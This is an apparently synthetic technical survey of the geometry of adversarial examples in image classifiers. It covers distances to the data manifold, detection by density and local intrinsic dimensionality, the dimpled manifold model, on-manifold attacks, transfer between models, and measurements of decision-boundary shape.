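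The reconstruction error can be much larger than the perturbation. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars. Clean test images were on average 7.88 from their reconstructions, while the perturbations that fooled the classifier had a length of about 0.3. If the two displacements are at right angles, the adversarial image is √(7.88² + 0.3²) = 7.886 from the surface, too close to 7.88 to distinguish it from a clean image. The mean squared error they report implies a much smaller reconstruction distance of about 0.55, but that is still larger than the perturbation.

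*Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis, Kernel Method* (2025) trains a second network to output the distance directly. Its training assumes a perfect autoencoder, so errors in the autoencoder carry over to the predicted distance.

Shamir and colleagues used their autoencoder only to find the directions of the manifold. They changed each of the k numbers slightly, decoded the result and recorded how the image shifted. The k shifts span an estimated tangent surface, which they used to split each perturbation. The surface must have the right orientation near the image, but it doesn't have to pass through the image.

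The table converts their average length ratios to approximate shares of squared length.

| Data | Dimensions (manifold / image) | Along the manifold, random direction | Along the manifold, adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 2.4% | 3.3% |

The adversarial perturbations left the data manifold at angles of roughly 74 to 80 degrees, which supports the description "roughly perpendicular". But compared with random directions, they pointed away from the manifold more on CIFAR-10 and aligned with it more on MNIST and ImageNet.

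Shamir and colleagues also forced the attack to stay along the estimated manifold. It then needed 3.6 times the usual distance on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. These ratios mostly follow from the measurements in the table, so they add little evidence that networks are especially weak away from the manifold. If the boundary is nearly flat, the expected ratio is ‖r‖/‖r_on‖, which was 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 in their measurements. A flat boundary facing a random direction would give about 7, 4.9 and 6.5.

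### Diffusion models as projections

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and recent work treats this denoising step as an approximate projection onto the manifold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, write it as

π̂(x) = x + σ²∇log p_σ(x)

where p_σ is the density of the data after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry. The network learns the gradient of log p_σ, known as the score. The length of the correction, σ²‖∇log p_σ(x)‖, then estimates the distance to the manifold with one call to the denoiser.

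They prove that the projection is wrong by at most Cσ|log σ| if the manifold is smooth and compact, the input is close enough to it, and σ is small enough. C depends on the manifold, so its value for photographs is unknown. The proof assumes a perfect denoiser, and the experiments concern constrained optimisation and planning, not adversarial images. Before using the method on adversarial images, it makes sense to check that the estimate responds correctly when clean images are moved by known amounts.

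If σ is too large, the denoiser also moves the input along the manifold towards denser data. Suppose the data in the drawing followed a normal distribution along the line, centred at 0 with standard deviation 2. The pushed circle is 0.54 from the line. The estimated distance would be 0.54 with σ = 0.1, 0.65 with σ = 1 and 1.07 with σ = 2. All of the error comes from movement along the line. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows that when the data lie on a flat surface, the part of the correction perpendicular to it is exact at every noise level.

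The noise level σ can also be too small. Noise moves an image with n entries by about σ√n, almost entirely away from the manifold, and *SSI-DM* (2026) proves that a noisy point's distance from a smooth manifold is very likely to be of the order of σ. For a CIFAR-10 perturbation of length 0.3, the matching noise level is 0.3/55.4 = 0.0054. At much lower levels, the adversarial image lies farther from the manifold than the noisy images used in training. Park, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, warn that the learned score is unreliable in such low-density regions. They train another network to estimate an image's noise level, which might also serve as a rough measure of distance, though they apply it only to samples during generation.

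However, the score doesn't have to be very accurate. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that at low noise, a coarsely learned score is enough to estimate the projection at the best possible worst-case rate. That rate can still be slow, as the neighbour calculation showed.

A denoiser can also split a perturbation r into a part along the manifold, r_on, and a part away from it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) explains that a denoiser's output changes when the input moves along the manifold but stays nearly constant when the input moves away from it. Multiplying the denoiser's matrix of derivatives by r therefore estimates r_on. Zhang and colleagues caution that a denoiser with accurate outputs can still have inaccurate derivatives.

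### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, look for the manifold in the classifier's own features, on the assumption that deeper layers flatten it. If φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and the model assigns x to class t, their score is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²)

summed over the training images xᵢ of class t. A low score suggests that x is far from the manifold of the class the model has chosen. Each score requires a comparison with every training image of that class, though the features of those images need computing only once.

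If the bandwidth σ is too small, the estimated density has gaps between training points, and a normal image can fall into one. If σ is too large, the estimate becomes so smooth that it hides real gaps.

The score also misses examples whose features lie close to those of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an attack and saw the density fall for the original class and rise for the wrong one. The two densities usually crossed near the point where the prediction changed. Continuing the attack past that point can therefore make an image look closer to the manifold even as its pixels move farther away.

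### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a k-dimensional surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^k. If F(d) is the probability that a data point lies within distance d of x, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of d × F′(d)/F(d) as d goes to zero. They estimate it from the distances d₁ to d_m to the m nearest neighbours:

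LID(x) = −1 / [(1/m) Σ ln(dᵢ/d_m)]

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7. If the point moves 4 units directly away from the surface that holds its neighbours, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7, and the LID rises to 5.9. The distances are now more alike, as they would be in a space with more dimensions.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can reveal a difference that density misses. In an example by Ma and colleagues, a normal and an adversarial point have equal kernel densities and equal average distances to their neighbours, but the normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point has an LID of 4.36. Estimating LID also takes little computation, because random batches of 100 images and 20 neighbours were enough to separate adversarial from normal examples.

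But LID doesn't measure the distance to the manifold. Moving the point by 0.3 instead of 4 raises its LID only from 1.69 to 1.73, so a perturbation much smaller than the gaps between neighbours barely changes LID in pixel space. Ma and colleagues compute LID in the network's layers, where the difference in LID grows with depth. Their result therefore depends on how the network responds to the perturbation.

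*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reports that local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is ineffective for adversarial examples made with a different network. An image's distance from the data manifold in pixel space doesn't depend on which network the attacker used, so a reliable measure of that distance wouldn't fail because the attacker switched networks.

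The choice of layer can also change the result. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested density, LID and two other measures on models that combine images and text. It scored how well each measure separates adversarial from clean images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For one model on ImageNet, density in the image encoder scored 96.8 when the attack targeted that encoder, but only 66.8 when the attack targeted the layer that combines image and text.

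An attacker who knows about the measure can also try to defeat it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call their method robust to such attacks, but on one set of photographs the LID score for one model fell from 99.4 to 31.6, well below chance. On another set, its score was still 83.8.

### Whether natural data have a manifold

All these methods assume that the data lie near a surface with a definite dimension, but real data may not. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the data space may not be perfectly smooth, or even have the same dimension everywhere. Different classes may also lie on separate manifolds. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), Brown and colleagues found evidence for this in 2023 in many common image datasets, where the estimated dimension differed between classes.

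The dimension can also depend on the scale of measurement. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a work on particle physics, explains that data can look like a thin surface at large scales but fill more dimensions at small scales, where noise becomes visible. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a set of images taken in light levels from daylight to near darkness, attributes the differences in estimated dimension between light levels to noise rather than to separate manifolds.

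Adversarial perturbations are small enough for noise to matter. Rounding each value of a CIFAR-10 image to 8 bits moves the image by about 0.06 on average, a fifth of the length of a 0.3 perturbation. Every stored photograph is therefore slightly off any ideal manifold, and an adversarial image's distance means little unless it is compared with the distances of clean images held out from the estimate.

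Estimates of a manifold's dimension vary widely even for simple data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave values from 8 to 15, and the eighth gave 85. For pictures of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26.

Such errors can reverse the conclusion about whether a perturbation follows the manifold. Suppose 5% of a perturbation's squared length lies along the estimated manifold of the digit 1. If the manifold has 8 dimensions, a random direction would have 1% along it, so the perturbation follows the manifold five times more closely than chance would predict. If it has 85 dimensions, the random share is 11%, so a perturbation with 5% avoids the manifold. The measured share also changes with the estimated dimension, so both shares need to be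 recomputed for each plausible dimension.

Errors in orientation matter too. If the estimated manifold is tilted by 5 degrees, up to 0.76% of the squared length of a perturbation perpendicular to the true manifold can appear to lie along it. That is more than the 0.65% of its squared length that a random direction in CIFAR-10 has along a 20-dimensional manifold, so the perpendicular perturbation could look like random noise.

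## Sorting inputs by manifold and decision boundary together

Two adversarial images can be equally far from the data manifold and still be different kinds of failure. One may lie right beside the decision boundary, while the other lies deep in a region where the model assigns high confidence to the wrong class. Telling them apart requires measuring the distance to the manifold, to the boundary, and to the data of the class that the model predicts.

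### Three places off the manifold

Feinman and colleagues assume that adversarial examples leave the manifold, and ask where they end up. Suppose an attack makes a model call a photograph of a dog a cat. The changed photograph can be:

- outlying, which means far from the cat images
- in a pocket, which means near the cat images but not among them, and far from the boundary between the two classes
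- at the border, which means near both the cat images and the boundary.

An outlying image gets a low density score, because few training images of cats have similar features in the network's last hidden layer. An image at the border may get a normal score, so Feinman and colleagues add a measure of the network's uncertainty. It relies on dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units. They leave dropout on after training, run the image through 50 random versions of the network, and compute how much the output y varies:

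U(x) = (average of ‖y‖²) − ‖average of y‖²

If half of the versions give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), then U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If all versions give the same probabilities, U is 0.

Pockets are the hardest type to detect because neither measure helps. The features look like a cat's, and the random versions of the network agree. Finding a pocket requires an estimate of the manifold precise enough to distinguish images near it from images on it, and a boundary search that starts from the changed image instead of the original.

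Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of an iterative gradient attack. One stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, and the other continued well past that point. The table shows how often each measure moved in the expected direction from its value on the original image.

| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Density fell, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
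| Stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Continued past it | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the longer attack nearly always left the network at least as confident in its wrong answer as it had been in the right one, but the image could still be detected by its density. The type of adversarial input therefore depends partly on when the attack stops, because a minimal perturbation ends beside the decision boundary and so can't end in a pocket.

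Feinman and colleagues trained a detector that combined both measures to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones. It scored 92.6 on MNIST, 85.5 on CIFAR-10 and 90.2 on SVHN, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but its training examples came from the same attacks used to test it. Stutz and colleagues note that many defences of that period, including detectors, later failed against new or specially designed attacks. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses local intrinsic dimensionality and a feature-distance method as baselines.

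The three cases describe positions in the network's features better than positions in pixel space. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.3 can bring an image at most 0.3 closer to any other image. In Risse and colleagues' sample of CIFAR-10, the closest images of different classes were 3.61 apart, so the changed dog would still be at least 3.31 from every cat in the sample. A small perturbation can reach a pocket in pixel space only if unseen cats lie much closer to the dog than any known cat does, but it can move the image most of the way to the cats in the network's features.

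### On-manifold examples

Some adversarial examples don't leave the manifold at all. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed version x̃ of an input with label y, where the model doesn't answer y although

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃)

for every other class y′. Here p is the probability under the data distribution, so the original class must still be the most likely one. The condition presupposes that x̃ lies on the manifold, since class probabilities mean nothing where data never occur.

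To find such examples in real images, Stutz and colleagues search through a generator:

1. For each class, train an encoder that turns an image into a latent code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image.
2. Encode the original image to get its code z.
3. Look for a change ζ to the code, with no entry larger than 0.3, that raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image dec(z + ζ).
4. Stop when the classifier's answer changes.

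A decoder trained only on 8s should draw only 8s, which is how the method tries to preserve the true label. This doesn't guarantee that the label is preserved, so people still have to check the result. The search made changes that a person can describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Because the decoders were imperfect, some of their images, including an oddly shaped A, weren't strictly on the true manifold.

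Stutz and colleagues then trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. As the training sets grew, test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The relation was clear for the artificial letters and EMNIST, but weaker for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where the decoders' images weren't close enough to the real images that the classifier gets wrong. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often regardless of test error.

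They conclude that resistance to on-manifold examples is essentially ordinary generalisation. An on-manifold example is an input that could have appeared in the test set, so an error on it is an ordinary error that an attacker searched for. Training on such examples also lowered test error, especially when there were few training images. Kindermans and Staats' curves are consistent with this, because attacks on the latent code did little damage to a network trained on millions of them.

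More data of the same kind should reduce on-manifold errors, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to protect a network from ordinary attacks.

### Confident answers far from any data

A model can also be confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a simple way to produce one. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class, keeping every pixel in its valid range, until the probability passes 0.9. The result still looks like noise to people.

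Images made this way sample the model's perceptual manifold for the class. The paper measures how widely they spread with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio equals 1 when all the variance lies in one direction, and the full number of dimensions when the variance is equal in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of one class. A thin curve that winds through every direction would also have a high ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the region is solid. A second method, based on distances to nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images, which also suggests that the network's region is high-dimensional.

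In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual attack by changing images greatly while keeping the model's answer the same. They found such inputs spread widely through the input space.

If people can't say what such an input shows, it isn't an adversarial example, but it should still have its own class. The model answers confidently when it should reject the input, and adversarial strength doesn't measure this failure.

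### Errors on two spheres

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because of errors on the manifold or because of the space around it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using data with an exactly defined manifold. The two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, so any sphere between them with the same center would separate the classes perfectly.

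They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it without leaving the manifold. After each gradient step, the attack rescaled the point to its original distance from the origin, which kept it a valid member of the same class. On the inner sphere, the errors the attack found were on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

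Errors can be this rare and this close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres:

1. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from typical points when they all sit together in one cap at a pole.
2. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator. A random point's height above it has a standard deviation of only 1/√500 ≈ 0.045.
3. A cap that covers 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. The average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than that, whatever the model.
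4. With one error in ten million, the limit is 5.2/√500 ≈ 0.23. Doubling this distance would require an error rate of about one in 10²⁵.

The spheres show that a network can have on-manifold adversarial examples even when a very large test finds no errors. The link Stutz and colleagues draw between on-manifold robustness and generalisation is therefore only a tendency, because test error is an average while an attack looks for the worst point nearby. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network with squared units, which suit the problem. It learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points, but when trained on one million, its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes even though it again made no errors in testing.

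The rival explanation can hardly apply in this test, because a sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, with only one direction leading off it at any point. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that vulnerability depends on the number of directions off the manifold, called the codimension. A network can learn a boundary that classifies points on the manifold well and nearby points off it badly, and each extra direction gives an attacker another way to reach those nearby points. If CIFAR-10 images lie near a 20-dimensional manifold, there are 3,052 such directions.

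The limit on distance is also less useful on manifolds with few dimensions. In 20 dimensions, with an error rate of one in ten million, the same formula gives a limit of 1.16, which is more than the sphere's radius. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors in their tests below 100 dimensions.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise off the manifold. In a simplified picture of their dimpled manifold model, natural images form a flat sheet halfway up a box, with patches of cats and patches of dogs. According to the model, training first moves the decision boundary until it lies almost flat against the sheet, which they call clinging, rather than forming vertical walls between the patches. The boundary then develops shallow dimples, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs.

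They argue that training produces this shape because it tests the boundary only on images that lie on the sheet. When the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, the network can put each patch on the correct side with only a gentle bend. The shortest way across the boundary is then a tiny vertical step. That would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and why they look like noise instead of the target class.

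Shamir and colleagues saw a small network's decision boundary first move close to the data and then form dimples, both for data on a line in a plane and for data on a sheet in three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as their model predicts, though it was already small before training.

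They also tested the two parts of a perturbation separately. In their examples, the off-manifold part alone almost changed the answer. The on-manifold part barely affected the scores, partly because it was much shorter than the off-manifold part, but it did look meaningful. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, it began to open the loops of the 8.

The same weakness can arise in a simpler way. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that a two-layer network trained on data in a flat subspace has adversarial perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. Each gradient update to the first layer's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting values. The network therefore stays sensitive to directions in which the training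 data don't vary. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) similarly notes that off-manifold gradients hardly change from their initial values.

In the dimpled manifold model, training builds up the steep off-manifold slope, whereas in the theorem the slope is there from the start and training fails to remove it. If the theorem's account is right, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights should help, and the theorem's paper shows that both do. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to curved manifolds. Real images also vary a little in almost every direction, so training does adjust some of the weights that the theorem treats as fixed.

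### Objections to the off-manifold account

The main objection comes from the relabelling experiment. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) describes the experiment as a challenge to accounts that treat perturbations as artefacts, because it shows that networks can learn from the perturbations.

Shamir and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a small distance e below the cats and e above the dogs. The attack moves the cats down by 2e and the dogs up by 2e, and the experimenters label the shifted cats as dogs and the shifted dogs as cats. When a second network is trained on these images, its boundary first clings to them, then bends back by e to fit the new labels. This puts it e below the original cats and e above the original dogs, where the first network's boundary was, so the second network classifies unmodified images correctly.

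This could happen, but the explanation works only if training avoids a simpler solution. A flat boundary at the height of the original sheet would also separate the shifted cats from the shifted dogs perfectly, though it could not classify unmodified images, which lie exactly on it. Only a schematic drawing supports the assumption that training avoids this boundary. Shamir and colleagues see the features account as compatible with theirs, and suggest that non-robust features correspond to off-manifold directions and robust ones to directions along the manifold.

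Yannic Kilcher, in a video about Shamir and colleagues' paper, disagreed with the model and proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead.

Attacks restricted to the manifold posed a more direct challenge. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared an ordinary pixel attack with one that changes a generator's latent code. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack.

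| Data and training | Pixel attack | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

The latent-code attack did better in four of the six comparisons, and by a wide margin on every adversarially trained network. This shows that adversarial training on pixels gives little protection against changes made through a generator. But the two attacks had different budgets, one on pixels and one on codes, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images can lie far from the originals, so the table can't show which attack is stronger for changes of the same size.

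Their other comparison is fairer because it gave both attacks the same Euclidean budget. They confined one attack to the directions in which the training images of each class vary most, and the other to the directions in which they vary least. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack restricted to the 500 highest-variance directions left 12% accuracy, while the one restricted to the 500 lowest-variance directions left 22%. An unrestricted attack left about 5%.

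This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, whose on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 needed 6.2 times the usual distance. The results differ partly because Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold directions with all 3,072, while Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of directions. Even if a network is more sensitive to each high-variance direction, an attacker can still cross the decision boundary over a shorter distance by using the other directions, because there are far more of them.

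Xiao and colleagues' 500 directions are also far more than the roughly 20 dimensions typically estimated for natural images. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* warns that simple linear methods can mistake off-manifold directions for on-manifold ones when the manifold is curved, so many of the 500 may not follow the manifold.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) defines on- and off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them, and links a network's vulnerability to classes that are hard to separate on the manifold. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that vulnerability can arise because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features interfere in ways an attacker can use. *On margin-based generalization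 prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls the cause of adversarial examples an open problem, and no later result covered here has solved it.

The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, for an ordinary network and a small perturbation budget, most adversarial examples will be off the manifold, if only because nearly all directions lead off it. On-manifold errors matter more when training data are scarce or the network has had adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues' model predicts the effect of adversarial training, because such training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, so the steepest direction toward the boundary runs more along the manifold.

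### Transfer between models

If different models agree near the manifold and disagree away from it, examples close to the manifold should fool more of them. Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) reported this pattern in *OMG-ATTACK*. They trained an image generator to mislead one network while a discriminator network learned to distinguish the generated images from real ones. The generated images were about as effective as leading attacks against the network the generator was trained to mislead, and significantly more effective against other networks.

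Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that ordinary attacks drift away from the manifold and end up exploiting quirks of the network under attack. Before computing each gradient, their method passes the image through an operator meant to suppress off-manifold changes. It also learns a better starting point. On ImageNet, across 16 attack configurations and 12 target networks, the method raised the average success rate on networks other than the attacked one from 22.5% to 39.3%.

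The gain is large but only indirect evidence about the manifold. The default operator resizes the image, which removes fine detail whether or not that detail lies off the manifold. With a basic iterative attack, the success rate was 15.2% without either addition, 20.2% with the operator, 20.0% with the learned starting point and 28.6% with both, so a large part of the improvement doesn't come from the operator alone. Some operators based on diffusion models, which are closer to a real projection, added another four to five percentage points. That fits the manifold explanation better than the resizing result does.

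A grader can use transfer as supporting evidence, but it can't replace measuring the distance. An example that fools several independently trained networks is more likely to follow directions that matter for the data, as the type 1 examples described earlier do. However, off-manifold perturbations can transfer too, and Shamir and colleagues list explaining this as the main open problem for their model.

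### Assigning a class

Before measuring anything, the grader has to define the manifold. Bar Tal and colleagues define it as the set of all images that a perfect classifier would assign to one of the classes. By that definition, an image of a dog with faint adversarial noise is still on the manifold because it still shows a dog, and so is every other adversarial example that keeps its true label. The categories below define the manifold more narrowly, as the surface near which natural images occur.

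The steps are:

1. Ask people what the changed input shows.
2. Estimate its distance to the manifold in at least two ways, and compare each result with clean images that played no part in the estimate. A workable cut-off is the distance within which 95% of the clean images fall.
3. If the input is off the manifold, compute its density score for the predicted class, and compare that with clean images of the class.
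4. Run a minimum-norm attack from the changed input to find how far it lies inside the wrong region. Clean images of the predicted class again provide the comparison.

| What people see | Distance to the manifold | Data of the predicted class | Boundary, from the changed input | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original class | Within the clean range | Any | Any | On-manifold adversarial example |
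| Original class | Beyond it | Far | Any | Off-manifold, outlying |
| Original class | Beyond it | Near | Far | Off-manifold, in a pocket |
| Original class | Beyond it | Near | Near | Off-manifold, at the border |
| Nothing recognisable | Beyond it | Any | Any | Confident answer unlike any data, if the model is confident |
| Another class | Any | Any | Any | Not an adversarial example |

The first worked input is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog that a model calls a cat after a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.3, though everyone who sees it says "dog". One estimate of the local manifold has 20 directions and captures 0.7% of the perturbation's squared length, and another has 128 directions and captures 3.2%. The remaining parts of the perturbation have lengths 0.299 and 0.295, about five times the 0.06 error that rounding to 8 bits causes in a clean image, so the input is off the manifold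 under both estimates. It is also outlying, because its density score for "cat" is lower than that of 97% of clean cats.

If the attacker had continued until the features looked like a typical cat's, the image could have moved into the pocket class, with the same true label and a larger perturbation. The class applies to this changed image, not to the original photograph or the model.

The second input, a borderline case, is a letter A from Stutz and colleagues' artificial dataset, where a program draws each letter in one of 1,000 typefaces. The attack has thickened the strokes and flattened the top, a change of length 1.5. The model classifies the result as an "H", although people still read it as an A. Suppose searching the program's possible outputs usually finds a match within 0.15 of a clean letter.

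If the search keeps the original typeface, as it does in Stutz and colleagues' work, the closest match is the original letter. The distance to the manifold is then 1.5, ten times the clean range, so the input counts as off-manifold. If the search may also change the typeface, it finds an A in a heavier face only 0.1 away, and the same input counts as an on-manifold adversarial example.

The second estimate is better here because the data include all 1,000 typefaces and the first estimate covers only a small part of them. The choice of estimate also changes the remedy, since an off-manifold input would call for adversarial training, while this one suggests that the model was trained on too few heavy typefaces. For photographs, nobody has a list of all the ways natural images can vary, so when two reasonable estimates disagree, the grader should report both classes and the estimate behind each.

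## Measuring how much of the surrounding space is misclassified

A search for the decision boundary returns a single point and doesn't measure how much of the space beyond it is misclassified. For example, the nearest error to a two-dimensional input might be 0.5 away. If the boundary is a straight line, about 20% of a circle of radius 1 around the input is misclassified. If the error is a spike 0.02 wide that reaches in from the circle's edge, the boundary distance is still 0.5, but only about 0.3% of the circle is misclassified.

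In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) define an input's adversarial volume as the volume within distance r of the input where the model's answer changes but people would still give the original one. The same volume can form a thin filament that comes close to the input or a compact ball at the edge of that range. They argue that random noise moves an attack out of a filament but not out of a ball, and that a filter that pushes images back towards the data manifold does the reverse.

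On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the filter alone raised accuracy under an L∞ attack from 0.2% to 1.0%, noise alone raised it to 25.5%, and both together raised it to 36.5%. An attack that averages over the noise cut the combined defense's accuracy to 18.9%, so some of the gain came from the noise interfering with the original attack. The results are consistent with errors of both shapes existing, but don't measure how common each is.

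Although adversarial volume is easy to define, it is almost impossible to sample. If a flat boundary lies 0.3 from a CIFAR-10 image, less than one part in 10²⁰⁰ of a ball of radius 0.5 around the image lies beyond the boundary, so randomly chosen points would practically never land there. Practical measures instead rely on counting directions, adding larger noise, or looking at how widely a whole class spreads.

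### Random directions

He, Li and Song (2018) showed in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* why checking a small neighbourhood isn't enough. They attacked a defence called region classification, which classifies 100 random points in a small cube around an input and returns the most common answer. On CIFAR-10 the defence corrected 71% of minimal adversarial examples, because most small steps from such an example lead back to the original class. Their attack looks for an example that the model gets wrong along with 19 displaced copies of it. The defence then got 5% right, although the average perturbation had grown only from 0.82 to 1.13 per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

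They then looked farther out, moving from each CIFAR-10 image along 1,000 random orthogonal directions and recording the distance at which the model's answer changed and the class it changed to. A classifier trained on these records told their new adversarial examples from clean images with 90.4% accuracy. However, on MNIST, no simple cut-off on the minimum or median distance separated the two groups.

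The MNIST measurements also have a technical fault, because clipping pixels to their valid range changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues later checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped directions was still at right angles, so the directions don't cover the input space evenly.

### The fifty nearest directions

Random directions mostly miss the places an attacker would choose. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, look for the directions in which the boundary is closest:

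1. Find the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image.
2. Find the shortest one at right angles to the first.
3. Continue until there are 50, keeping each at right angles to all the earlier ones and every pixel within its range.
4. Pick 100 random directions in the space that the perturbations span, and find the boundary along each by binary search.

The search is greedy, and each distance is an upper bound. Paiton and colleagues ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, using two architectures with and without adversarial training. The search found all 50 directions for every image. The distance grew more slowly than the number of directions, and most of the growth came in the first few directions.

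Their accuracy figures for one architecture give the number of images, out of 100, for which the boundary lies within a given Euclidean distance:

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

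At the usual budget of 0.5, an attacker has at least ten independent ways to change the ordinary network's answer on all 100 images. After adversarial training, this is true for only 4 of them.

The boundary must bend around the image, because flat boundaries couldn't produce 50 directions. A path at right angles to the shortest one runs parallel to a flat boundary and never meets it, so flat boundaries with the nine other classes would give at most nine directions. A search that slightly missed the shortest path would find more, but an error of 10 degrees would put the next crossing almost six times as far away. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature on 50 images and found that it was much greater in the directions from their search than in random ones. That explains how Fawzi and colleagues could find nearly flat boundaries when they tested random directions.

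Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, with the most flattening close to the images. It also changed which classes lie nearby. The wrong answers were spread more evenly over the other classes for eight of the ten original classes, though for only six in the wider architecture. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature far more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

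Paiton and colleagues say their results refute both Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets and a 2019 proposal by Yu and colleagues that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. The evidence against isolation is good for these networks, because the boundary usually stayed close between the 50 directions too. But the distances leave out sampled directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, and for the ordinary network these were up to 60% of the sample. The method also records only where a direction first leaves the correct class, so it can't distinguish a thick region of errors from a thin one.

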